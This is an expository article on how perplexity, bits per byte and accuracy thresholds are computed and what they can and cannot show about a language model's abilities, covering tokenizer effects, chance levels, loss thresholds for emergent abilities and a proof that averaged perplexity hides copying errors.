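# Perplexity and accuracy thresholds as evidence of what a language model has learned

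## What perplexity and accuracy measure, and what a threshold is taken to show

Perplexity and accuracy are the scores researchers most often use to judge a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a given text. Accuracy is the share of test questions it answers correctly. Researchers often set a threshold for one of these scores and, when a model crosses it, conclude that the model has learned grammar, arithmetic, or whatever else the test covers. How far that conclusion follows depends on what the score measures and on which of several different claims the threshold is used to support.

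### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

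The loss (in full, cross-entropy loss) is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually occur. For a text of N tokens, with xᵢ for the i-th:

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

PPL = exp(L)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits and the perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss, which gives the same perplexity as natural logarithms. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, and a model guessing evenly among V tokens has a perplexity of V. Because perplexity always increases with loss, a threshold on one is also a threshold on the other. For example, a loss of 3.28 nats is a perplexity of about 26.6.

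Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits a text as well as on the probability the model gives that text. Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gives them the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. In bits, their negative log probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 2, which total 8 and average 2, so the perplexity is 4. Now suppose a second model's tokenizer splits the same text into eight tokens, and the total is again 8 bits. Both models give the text the same probability, 1/256, but the second averages 1 bit per token and has a perplexity of 2. A threshold requiring perplexity below 3 would pass the second model and fail the first only because their tokenizers split the text differently.

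The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte divides the total cost in bits by the number of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text (one for each plain English letter). Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write the conversion in a form equivalent to this one, where B is the number of bytes and L uses natural logarithms:

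BPB = (N / B) · (L / ln 2)

If the text in the example is 16 bytes long, both models score 0.5 bits per byte. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) relies on the same reasoning. The information in a text equals the number of words times the bits per word, and it also equals the number of bytes times the bits per byte.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is only partly independent of the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. Two systems get the same bits per byte if they assign identical probabilities to each text, but untrained models with different tokenizers get different scores. An untrained model guesses roughly evenly among its V tokens, so each token takes about log₂ V bits. A larger vocabulary raises that number but also splits the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects do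 not cancel. On English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000, and untrained models using two different tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. This happens because the common method of building a tokenizer makes frequent strings into single tokens, so even guessing over the vocabulary favours ordinary text. An absolute threshold in bits per byte therefore applies to the tokenizer and model together, because the tokenizer determines part of the score before training starts.

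Perplexity also depends on how the evaluator splits the text. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context length, so evaluators commonly cut longer documents into separate chunks. The first tokens of each chunk are hard to predict because the model has almost no preceding text to use. As Biderman and colleagues note, this favours models with a longer context length, because their documents are split into fewer chunks. A perplexity value therefore means little unless the reader knows which text, tokenizer and chunking method were used.

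### Accuracy, chance level and ceiling

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Almost all the difficulty is in deciding which answers count as correct. Under exact match, an answer is correct only if it matches the reference answer character for character or token for token. Biderman and colleagues describe a version in which the evaluator checks whether every token of the reference answer is the model's most probable token at its position, and gives a score of zero if any is not.

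Evaluators often score multiple-choice questions without having the model generate any text. They append each option to the question in turn, add up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, and treat the option with the highest sum as the model's answer. This works even for a half-trained model that cannot yet follow instructions, which *In Case You Missed It* (2024) gives as one reason for scoring by likelihood. The answer can change if evaluators divide each sum by the option's length in tokens. Suppose option A has two tokens with probability 1/4 each, and option B has five tokens with probability 1/2 each. A has the higher sum, at −4 bits against −5, but B has the higher average, at −1 bit per token against −2. Evaluators regularly use both methods. A third method subtracts the log-probability the option would have without the question. Biderman and colleagues call it nonstandard,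 and researchers have applied it only to certain tasks.

The layout of the question has an even larger effect. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options with labels, and the evaluator scores the labels A, B, C and D. Biderman and colleagues ran several open models both ways on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions that nearly all have four options. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% in the cloze format and 25.9% in the lettered format, while Mixtral-8x7B rose from 56.7% to 81.3%. With a threshold of 35%, an evaluator would conclude from the cloze score that Falcon-7B had learned some science, and from the lettered score that it had learned none.

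That 25.9% is indistinguishable from the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, which for four options is 25%. A model can reach chance without anything resembling a guess. On a two-way choice, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) points out, a coin flip and a program that always returns the same response arrive at the same baseline. Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models always chose the first label on MMLU, a four-option exam across 57 subjects, and scored 22.95%, the fraction of questions whose correct answer happens to stand first. Small tests add luck: of the models that merely guess on 100 four-option questions, about 3% will get 34 or more right. To make tests with different chance levels comparable, researchers sometimes rescale, and Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give the usual formula, with both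 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Scores below chance become 0. On a four-option test, 62.5% becomes 0.5.

A test's ceiling is the highest score a model can validly earn on it. Suppose the answer key of a 100-question test is wrong on six questions. A model that answers every question correctly then scores 94, and a model that scores 97 must have matched some of the key's wrong answers. Ambiguous questions and faulty graders also lower the ceiling, so the gap between a model's score and 100% often overstates how much it can still improve.

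### Inside a model and along a training run

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. The model turns the token into a long list of numbers, and each layer computes an update from this list and adds the update to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token. Loss and accuracy are calculated from these probabilities alone.

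Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Each model in Pythia, an open family that researchers use to study training, has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, one at every power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from then until step 143,000. Scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that accuracy on ARC Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters.

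A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random choices. In a training run, it determines the initial parameters and the order of the data, so changing it produces a different model with the same design and training text. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 Pythia runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, and found training broadly consistent apart from some outlier runs. Small effects are less stable across seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a warm-up phase on artificial strings changed the score on the grammar test BLiMP by between −0.3 and +0.9 points across three seeds. The seed and the stopping point can therefore determine whether a single run ends up just above or just below a threshold.

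### Choosing between models

The most modest use of a threshold is to set a qualifying mark. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, entrants try to train a small model on one machine to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the shortest time. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the competition into a test for AI agents. The competition's record fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under 3 minutes by May 2025, and *Aster* (2026) reports a record of 95.2 seconds. As *Progress over Points* (2025) notes, the loss value mainly serves as an entry requirement. The text and the machine stay the same, and ranking entries by time requires no claim about what the trained model knows.

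The score matters more when a developer trains small models on several candidate datasets and keeps the dataset whose model does best. Heineman and colleagues measured how often this works by counting the pairs of datasets that ranked in the same order with small models (150 million parameters) as with large ones (a billion). When they ranked the models by exact match on Minerva MATH, a mathematics test, the two sizes agreed on 51.0% of pairs, about what chance would produce. When they used bits per byte on the correct answers instead, agreement rose to 90.0%. Across all 30 tests, the same change raised agreement from 77.0% to 83.7%. Small models solve so few of the harder problems that pass-or-fail scores barely separate the datasets, but the probability these models give to the right answer already differs from one dataset to the next.

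Schaeffer and Koyejo found what looks like the opposite. They took 85 models that share a network design and were trained on the same documents but use different tokenizers, and compared bits per byte on each test's own text with the test score. The correlation ranged from +0.02 on BLiMP to −0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a perfect relation would be −1. They explain that, in a multiple-choice test, the bits needed to encode a correct answer are the sum of those needed to produce one of the listed options at all, to pick the right one among them, and to spell it out in a particular way. Accuracy depends only on the second part, while in 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first. The two findings are compatible because Heineman and colleagues compared datasets rather than tokenizers, and bits per byte can be the better measure for choosing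 a dataset even if it is a poor one for choosing a tokenizer.

Qian and colleagues give a more worrying example, since both of its evaluation setups are defensible. They trained six Norwegian models on six different collections of text and scored them twice. The first setup used the cloze format and accuracy, while the second used letters and the probability of the correct answer. The setups also had different rules for rescaling and averaging. The two rankings were largely reversed, and the collection that ranked best under the first setup ranked worst under the second. The rank correlation was −0.6, which for six models without ties means that 12 of the 15 pairs changed order.

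### Onset, competence and saturation

Choosing between models requires only knowing which is better, but a threshold is used to support a claim about how far a single model has learned some property. From weakest to strongest, the claim may be that the model has begun to learn the property (onset), that it has learned it (competence), or that it has nothing more to learn about it (saturation).

Researchers usually claim that an ability has appeared when accuracy rises above chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of claim famous. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better. This comparison uses separate models, so it shows the scale at which the ability appears. Checkpoints can show when an ability appears within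 a single training run. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed the smallest Pythia model through all 154 checkpoints and nine seeds to see when it begins to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. To support a claim about when an ability appears, a researcher has to rule out luck, a bias such as always choosing one letter, and normal variation between checkpoints and seeds. The researcher also has to show that the model hasn't merely learned the answer format, because a model that had already learned some science would show the same jump once it learned how to use the answer letters.

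A flat accuracy score is weaker evidence that a model has learned nothing than it seems. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six tasks with sudden jumps in accuracy and found that loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was near chance. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that never beat chance on ARC Challenge, although its loss on the correct answers kept falling along a regular curve. Accuracy tends to show learning only after it has begun, which is part of the appeal of using a loss threshold instead, such as the proposed value of 2.2. A single training run is also not enough to establish when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes and found that abilities appear abruptly and at random points in training, when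 the model learns which earlier tokens it needs for the task.

A score well above chance is not enough to show that a model is competent at a task. A model that adds three-digit numbers correctly 90% of the time may have learned the procedure and slip occasionally, may fail only on sums with two carries, or may have seen many of the sums in training. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to use sums the model has not seen, break the score down by type of problem, and try problems outside the tested range. Going outside the range can change the conclusion. In Wei and colleagues' list, GPT-3 rises above near-zero accuracy on three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, but on four- and five-digit problems only at 175 billion. A researcher who relied on a threshold on the three-digit test would have concluded that the 13-billion-parameter model had learned addition, although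 it could hardly add longer numbers.

The strongest claim is saturation, meaning that a model has nothing left to learn, but the word also has a narrower use. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark, or standard test, saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest scores observed on it. If they are indistinguishable but well below that level, it uses the term stagnation. Both terms describe a test that can no longer separate the top models. To show that a model has nothing left to learn, a researcher must also show that the test covers the property in question, that harder or newer items would not lower the score, and that neither the test's ceiling nor a pause in training explains the plateau.

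In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI writes that Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with 98% (97.6% in its table), and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with 99.9%. According to a footnote, the ARC-AGI-3 figure comes from OpenAI's own software setup, which changes two settings. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The newer flaws may simply be harder, so the drop does not prove memorisation, but it does show that the 100% did not mean Astra had fully mastered the skill.

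### Layer depth and structural depth

Researchers also use scores to argue about how "deep" a model's grasp of something is, but "deep" has two unrelated meanings. Layer depth is how far along the stack of layers the model computes a property, or how far along a researcher can read it out of the residual stream. Structural depth is whether the model has learned to represent the rule or structure behind a task, or only surface cues that usually give the same answer.

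English verb agreement illustrates the difference between structural depth and layer depth. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys". A model could find the subject of the sentence, or it could copy the number of the nearest noun, which here would give the wrong verb. If a test consists mostly of sentences like "the keys to the cabinets are on the table", both methods score near 100%, so the accuracy is not evidence of structural depth. If the test includes only sentences in which the two nouns differ in number, a high score is evidence of structural depth, because copying the nearest noun fails. Neither test shows which layer determines the verb's number. A model that does this in its third layer and one that does it in its twentieth produce the same verb and can have the same loss. Finding the layer requires measurements inside the model, for instance with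 probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from the model's internal activations.

Wei and colleagues suggest one way to infer layer depth from a score. If a problem requires l sequential steps, a model might need a number of layers proportional to l, so success on long problems would imply that many layers are at work. They offer this as an intuition, but a model that writes out its intermediate steps runs through all its layers again for each token, so it can take more steps than it has layers. A model may also use a surface cue instead of taking the steps, in which case a high score would be misleading about both the number of steps it takes and the number of layers it uses.

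## Using a pre-training loss value to mark when an ability appears

Pre-training is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of general text. If an ability always appeared when the loss on that text reached a certain value, developers could tell from the loss alone whether a model had begun to acquire it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that such values exist in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They put the value for examination questions and school mathematics at about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9.

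Du and colleagues turned to loss because model size is an unreliable guide to a model's abilities. LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, which they attribute to more training tokens and better filtering of the text. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can also finish with different losses, depending on how their developers divided it between model size and training text.

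### One curve for models of different sizes

Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same corpus of English and Chinese text in a ratio of four to one. All three used the same tokenizer and network design. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The 12 test datasets cover six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese: factual questions, choosing the likeliest continuation of a description, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, examination questions, and mathematical word problems.

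When Du and colleagues plotted scores against pre-training loss, the points from the three models fell along a single curve on all 12 datasets. A small model late in training and a large one early in training got about the same score if their losses were equal. When the team plotted the scores against computation instead, the three models followed different curves on most tasks, so loss was the better predictor of scores.

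On eight of the twelve datasets, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. On the other four, scores stayed at chance for part of the training. MMLU accuracy stayed around 25% until the loss had fallen to about 2.2 and then climbed. The same happened on C-Eval (a Chinese examination set), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The jump remained on MMLU and C-Eval when Du and colleagues used the probability of the correct option as the score, so it did not depend on pass-or-fail scoring.

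The four tests share a threshold, which is surprising, but they are not four independent confirmations, because one is a translation of another and two are examinations. The tests also differ in how precisely they locate the turning point. A small rise above chance is harder to distinguish from luck on C-Eval, which has 1,346 questions, than on MMLU, which has 14,042.

Learning the answer format could also produce a late jump, but results on RACE, an English reading test, count against that explanation. RACE prompts contain multiple-choice questions and worked examples, much like MMLU prompts, yet RACE scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tasks are simply harder. MMLU requires a wide range of knowledge, while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

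Checkpoints from the middle of a run are not quite the same as finished models, because developers usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each training update) as a run proceeds, and loss reaches its lowest point only when that schedule ends. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with its own complete schedule, using 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. The final scores again fell largely on shared curves, which supports the claim that models with equal loss perform equally well. But all 28 models stayed close to chance on the four late tasks, so they can't confirm that the ability appears at a loss of 2.2.

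The shared curve between loss and score has fairly broad support, but the loss value of 2.2 comes from three training runs on one corpus, and results from other developers' models can't confirm it either. Du and colleagues read losses and scores for four LLaMA models off the graphs in Meta's paper and found that most points lay on one trend for each of six tasks. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which did worse than smaller models at equal loss during the first tenth of its training. The Pythia models also shared a curve on each of six tasks. But the largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta published no training curves for LLaMA on those tests. The three main models showed turning points on three further tasks on which Wei and colleagues had reported sudden jumps.

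### From a loss threshold to a model size

Wei and colleagues had defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Du and colleagues replace size with loss: an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower pre-training loss have it. They write the score, rescaled so that chance is 0, as a function of the loss L:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

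Here η is the loss threshold and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. A model whose loss is just below η has begun to do better than chance, and how well it does as its loss falls further depends on f.

The older definition follows from this one once the amount of training text is fixed. Loss then falls with the number of parameters N according to a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs:

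L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability appears when L(N) < η. Subtracting L∞ from both sides gives (N₀ / N)^α < η − L∞, and solving for N gives the size threshold:

N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

As an invented example, let L∞ be 1.8, α be 0.25 and N₀ be 100 million. A loss threshold of 2.2 then corresponds to a model of 3.9 billion parameters. If the true threshold were 2.1, the required size would be 12.3 billion, so a small error in the loss threshold causes a large error in the predicted size. If L∞ were 2.2 or higher, no model trained on that amount of text would acquire the ability, whatever its size. More text lowers L∞, which is why a smaller model trained on more text can overtake a larger one.

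If an ability appears at a particular loss, size thresholds should also be less sharp when researchers pool models with different training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an analysis of this kind by Sun and Wang, who compared 1,186 public models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the 12 tests showed a sharp transition with size. Models of equal size in such a collection can have very different losses, so this result doesn't refute a loss threshold.

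### Why the average need not decide one task

Du and colleagues point out that a link between pre-training loss and task performance is not a mathematical necessity. The probability that a model gives to a correct answer y after a prompt x depends on the loss on that answer:

p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ(y | x))

In this formula, ℓ is the total over the answer's tokens. The pre-training loss L has the same form but averages over every token in every document, and documents differ in difficulty. If the corpus contains nothing like the prompt, ℓ also depends on how well the model generalises, which can vary with model size and other factors even when L is the same.

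Two models with the same average loss can differ greatly in mathematics. Suppose that 1% of a corpus is mathematics. One model has a loss of 2.20 on both the mathematics and the rest, while another has 3.19 on the mathematics and 2.19 on the rest. Both average 2.20, because the second model's advantage of 0.01 on 99% of the text offsets its deficit of 0.99 on the mathematics. But if each token of a five-token mathematical answer has the model's typical loss on mathematics, the first model assigns the answer about 140 times the probability that the second does.

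Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, show that such differences can arise in practice. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large web corpus. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them. Their explanation is that training allocates a model's limited capacity where it reduces the loss most, so a small specialised subset gets none until learning it would reduce the loss more than other uses of that capacity. The critical share is lower for larger models. Changing the mixture can therefore determine whether a model learns a body of facts, even when those facts make up too little of the text to affect the average loss much.

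The single curves that Du and colleagues found between loss and scores are an empirical regularity that depends on a fixed mixture of training data. Their overall loss, averaged over English and Chinese text, predicted scores in both languages. They infer that the models learned the two languages at a similar pace. A different ratio of English to Chinese could change how the average loss relates to the loss in either language.

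### What happens when the training text changes

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested which choices alter the relation. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared losses with losses, leaving accuracy aside: the loss on general text with the loss on correct answers in tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, in which a model must choose the likeliest continuation of a description. Across their models, a shifted power law described the relation well, though less well early in training:

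L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the loss on one text, for example held-out web pages, and L_y is the loss on the other, for example the answers to MMLU. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model trained on the given corpus could reach on each text. K and κ set the slope and bend of the curve.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one factor at a time, retrained, and checked whether the new checkpoints lay on the old curve. Model size, context length and the settings of the training algorithm had almost no effect. Changing the tokenizer made a small difference when loss was measured in bits per byte. So did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of earlier text in a fixed size. Changing the pre-training corpus moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile, a widely used corpus, shifted it slightly.

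Their comparison of models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, shows the size of the effect. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a general web corpus. Lower values are better throughout.

| Training corpus | Design | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on ARC-Easy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
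| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 6.07 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 6.25 |

The Mamba models trained on The Pile and on C4 have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, 3.32 and 3.31, but the Pile model is ahead by 0.53 on MMLU answers and the C4 model is ahead by 0.29 on HellaSwag answers. A developer could not predict how either model does on both tests from its FineWeb-Edu loss alone. When the two designs are trained on the same corpus, their results are much closer but not identical. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu differ by 0.46 at equal loss.

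The power law also explains why a threshold such as 2.2 does not carry over to another corpus. Suppose that a model begins to beat chance on a test when its loss on the answers reaches some value L_y*. Solving the equation for L_x gives the corresponding threshold on general text:

L_x* = E_x + ((L_y* − E_y) / K)^(1/κ)

All four constants on the right can change with the corpus, so the threshold can too. This calculation is optimistic, because accuracy on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and L_y* may not be constant. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable, and suggest measuring all models on one public text with a correction for vocabulary size.

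### Tasks whose scores do not follow loss

Measuring every model's loss on the same text solves only part of the problem, because the result depends on which text researchers choose. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models that Gadre and colleagues (2024) had trained on several corpora. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

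Lourie and colleagues also asked how often task scores follow loss in a simple way. They looked for tasks on which the score y is close to a straight line once the loss L has been put through an exponential:

y = a · exp(c · L) + b

Of 46 tasks, 18 (39%) fitted this form closely. The paper sorts the other 28 into five groups: scores that got worse as loss fell, scores that changed direction, noisy scores, scores with no trend, and "breakthrough" scores that stayed flat and then rose steeply. It gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another analyst might count a few tasks differently.

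The equation behind the 39% figure is a tool for extrapolation, not a test of loss thresholds. A task that behaved exactly as MMLU did for Du and colleagues would fail to fit it, because its curve is flat above a loss of 2.2. Breakthrough tasks are therefore what we would expect if loss thresholds exist. Tasks on which scores fell as loss fell, or rose and then fell, are a problem for thresholds, because a model can cross a threshold and later lose the ability it was supposed to mark.

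A test may also show no trend because the models' losses cover too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of 200 checkpoints from Magnusson and colleagues (2025), whose models had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson and colleagues' checkpoints covered a narrow range of losses and showed no trend. Gadre and colleagues' models covered a wider range, and the trend was clearer. On Commonsense QA, Gadre and colleagues' scores changed direction, while Magnusson and colleagues' followed a clean curve. The two groups had used different prompts and different numbers of answer choices. A loss threshold is therefore specific to a version of a test as well as to a corpus.

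### The perplexity–capability correspondence

Two of the same researchers later made a narrower claim. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) propose that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. They call this the perplexity–capability correspondence and base it mainly on the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. It applies even when no one knows the loss at which an ability will appear. If one network design reaches every loss with less compute than another on the same data, it should also reach every ability with less compute, including abilities that no one can predict.

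*Small-Scale Experiments* assumes that loss corresponds to accuracy on tasks, then checks this in one case. The researchers trained many models, with 4 to 134 million parameters, that applied normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers inside the model) either before or after each layer's update. They plotted accuracy against loss on several tasks, and the two designs followed a common trend. But models this small can make progress only on easy tasks such as ARC-Easy, so the check did not cover examinations or mathematics, where Du and colleagues had found thresholds.

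The paper's conclusion that loss "fully captures capability" on fixed data is stronger than this evidence supports. The Mamba and Llama models above had equal loss on the same corpus but still differed noticeably on ARC-Easy, and Liu and colleagues (2023) found models with equal pre-training loss that performed differently after further training. It is safer to conclude that, when the data is fixed and each model is well tuned, equal loss usually means similar performance on the tasks researchers have tried. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also state explicitly that changing the data breaks this correspondence, so a developer cannot use it to choose between corpora.

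### Loss after pre-training

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or perform particular tasks. The final pre-training loss is fixed before this stage, so it doesn't reflect what post-training adds. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning can improve performance on unseen tasks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Their loss threshold of 2.2 applies to models before post-training.

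During post-training, developers can measure a new loss on held-out examples of the task. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge tested whether this loss predicts the quality of the answers. They work at Baseten, which trains models for customers, and used four customer datasets. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, either by updating all the parameters or by training a small set of added ones. GPT-5.5 graded the answers by criteria the customers had helped set.

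Runs with lower loss generally produced better answers when the model, dataset and training method were fixed. The rank correlation between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 to −0.88 across the four combinations of model and method. The setup favoured this result, because O'Neill and colleagues had built the training examples by revising answers until they passed the same evaluation, so a model that predicts those examples well is likely to score well on it.

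Loss tracked grades less well across model families than within them. Before any fine-tuning, O'Neill and colleagues measured nine models from the Qwen and Llama families. Within each family, models with lower loss received better grades, but the correlation across all nine was only −0.35. On some datasets, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but received lower grades. The families use different tokenizers, which may account for part of the gap in loss per token. The choice of dataset mattered even more, explaining 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss across runs, while learning rate and the number of examples per update each explained at most 7%. A fixed loss value would therefore mostly separate easy datasets from hard ones. These results concern ranking runs by fine-tuning loss, and O'Neill and colleagues did not look for a loss value at which an ability appears.

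### When the inference holds

A developer who wants to use a loss threshold has to find it on their own corpus by training at least one model past the point where the ability appears and testing checkpoints on both sides of that point. Even a small model can take a lot of compute to get there. The 1.5-billion-parameter models that Du and colleagues trained on up to 500 billion tokens stayed near chance on MMLU, and only the run that continued to 3 trillion tokens rose above it. That run took eight days on 256 GPUs.

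One run is also too few to establish a threshold, because the point at which an ability appears varies with the random seed. Berti and colleagues describe a related experiment by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), who reset part of two small Qwen models and continued their training with 80 seeds on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style questions. The runs clustered into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. If runs with the same overall loss can end up in different groups, the threshold is a range of losses in which success becomes more likely. Berti and colleagues also stress that the evidence from Du and colleagues is correlational. It does not identify what changes inside a model at a loss of 2.2, so there is no independent way to check whether a new model has undergone that change.

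Once the developer has measured the threshold, they can apply it to another model trained with the same corpus, mixture and tokenizer, as long as they measure loss on the same held-out text and the ability with the same version of the test. If the new model's loss is well above the threshold, the developer can expect it to perform at chance. If its loss is below the threshold, the best estimate of its score is what earlier models scored at that loss. The developer has to run the test if the loss is close to the threshold, if the corpus has changed at all, even just by removing duplicates, or if the model has been post-trained.

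Crossing the loss threshold is evidence that an ability has begun to appear, but not that the model is good at it. Developers also can't assume that more abilities will appear at lower losses, because Du and colleagues warn that larger models may bring no new turning points.

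## How averaging and confidence let perplexity miss errors

Two models trained on the same corpus can reach the same loss on the same text and still differ in errors that matter. Perplexity can miss these errors because it averages over every token, so a mistake on one decisive token hardly changes it. It also depends on how confident a model is, so a model that gives more right answers can have the worse perplexity.

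### One wrong token in a long text

Suppose a court report of 10,000 tokens names the defendant on its first page and again in its last token. A model that has kept track of the case gives the final name a probability of 0.9, and a model that has lost track gives it 0.001. The second model's loss on that token is higher by ln(900), or 6.8 nats. Averaged over the whole report, the difference is 0.0007 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.007, too small a change for any practical threshold to separate the two models.

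Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a large class of transformers must make some errors that the average hides. They use a copying task in which the model receives a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and has to reproduce the string exactly.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. Its method of encoding positions must meet a technical condition called compactness, which most methods in common use do.
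- The model always outputs the symbol it considers most probable.
- There is at least one endless string, α, that the model can copy. Wherever the researchers cut α off, the model gives each correct bit a probability clearly above 1/2.

Veličković and colleagues cut α off after N bits and flip one bit to make a second string, β. They apply a theorem by Pasten and colleagues (2025). Under this theorem, if two inputs have the same length, end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's output probabilities for them are almost equal. α and β differ in only one position out of N, so the theorem applies once N is large enough. When the model receives β, it therefore still gives every bit of α a probability above 1/2 and outputs α instead of copying β.

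The log-perplexity on β (log-perplexity is another name for the loss) is an average of N terms. All but one are nearly the same as the terms for α. The remaining term belongs to the flipped bit and may be large, but it has an upper limit, because the proof assumes that the software keeps every probability above some small value p_min. This gives approximately:

log-perplexity on β ≤ log-perplexity on α + (1/N) · log(1/p_min)

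The last term shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. If the model gives each bit of α a probability of at least 1 − γ, its log-perplexity on β eventually falls below −log(1 − γ) plus any margin, however small. The log-perplexity on β tends to zero only if the model copies α with complete certainty (γ = 0).

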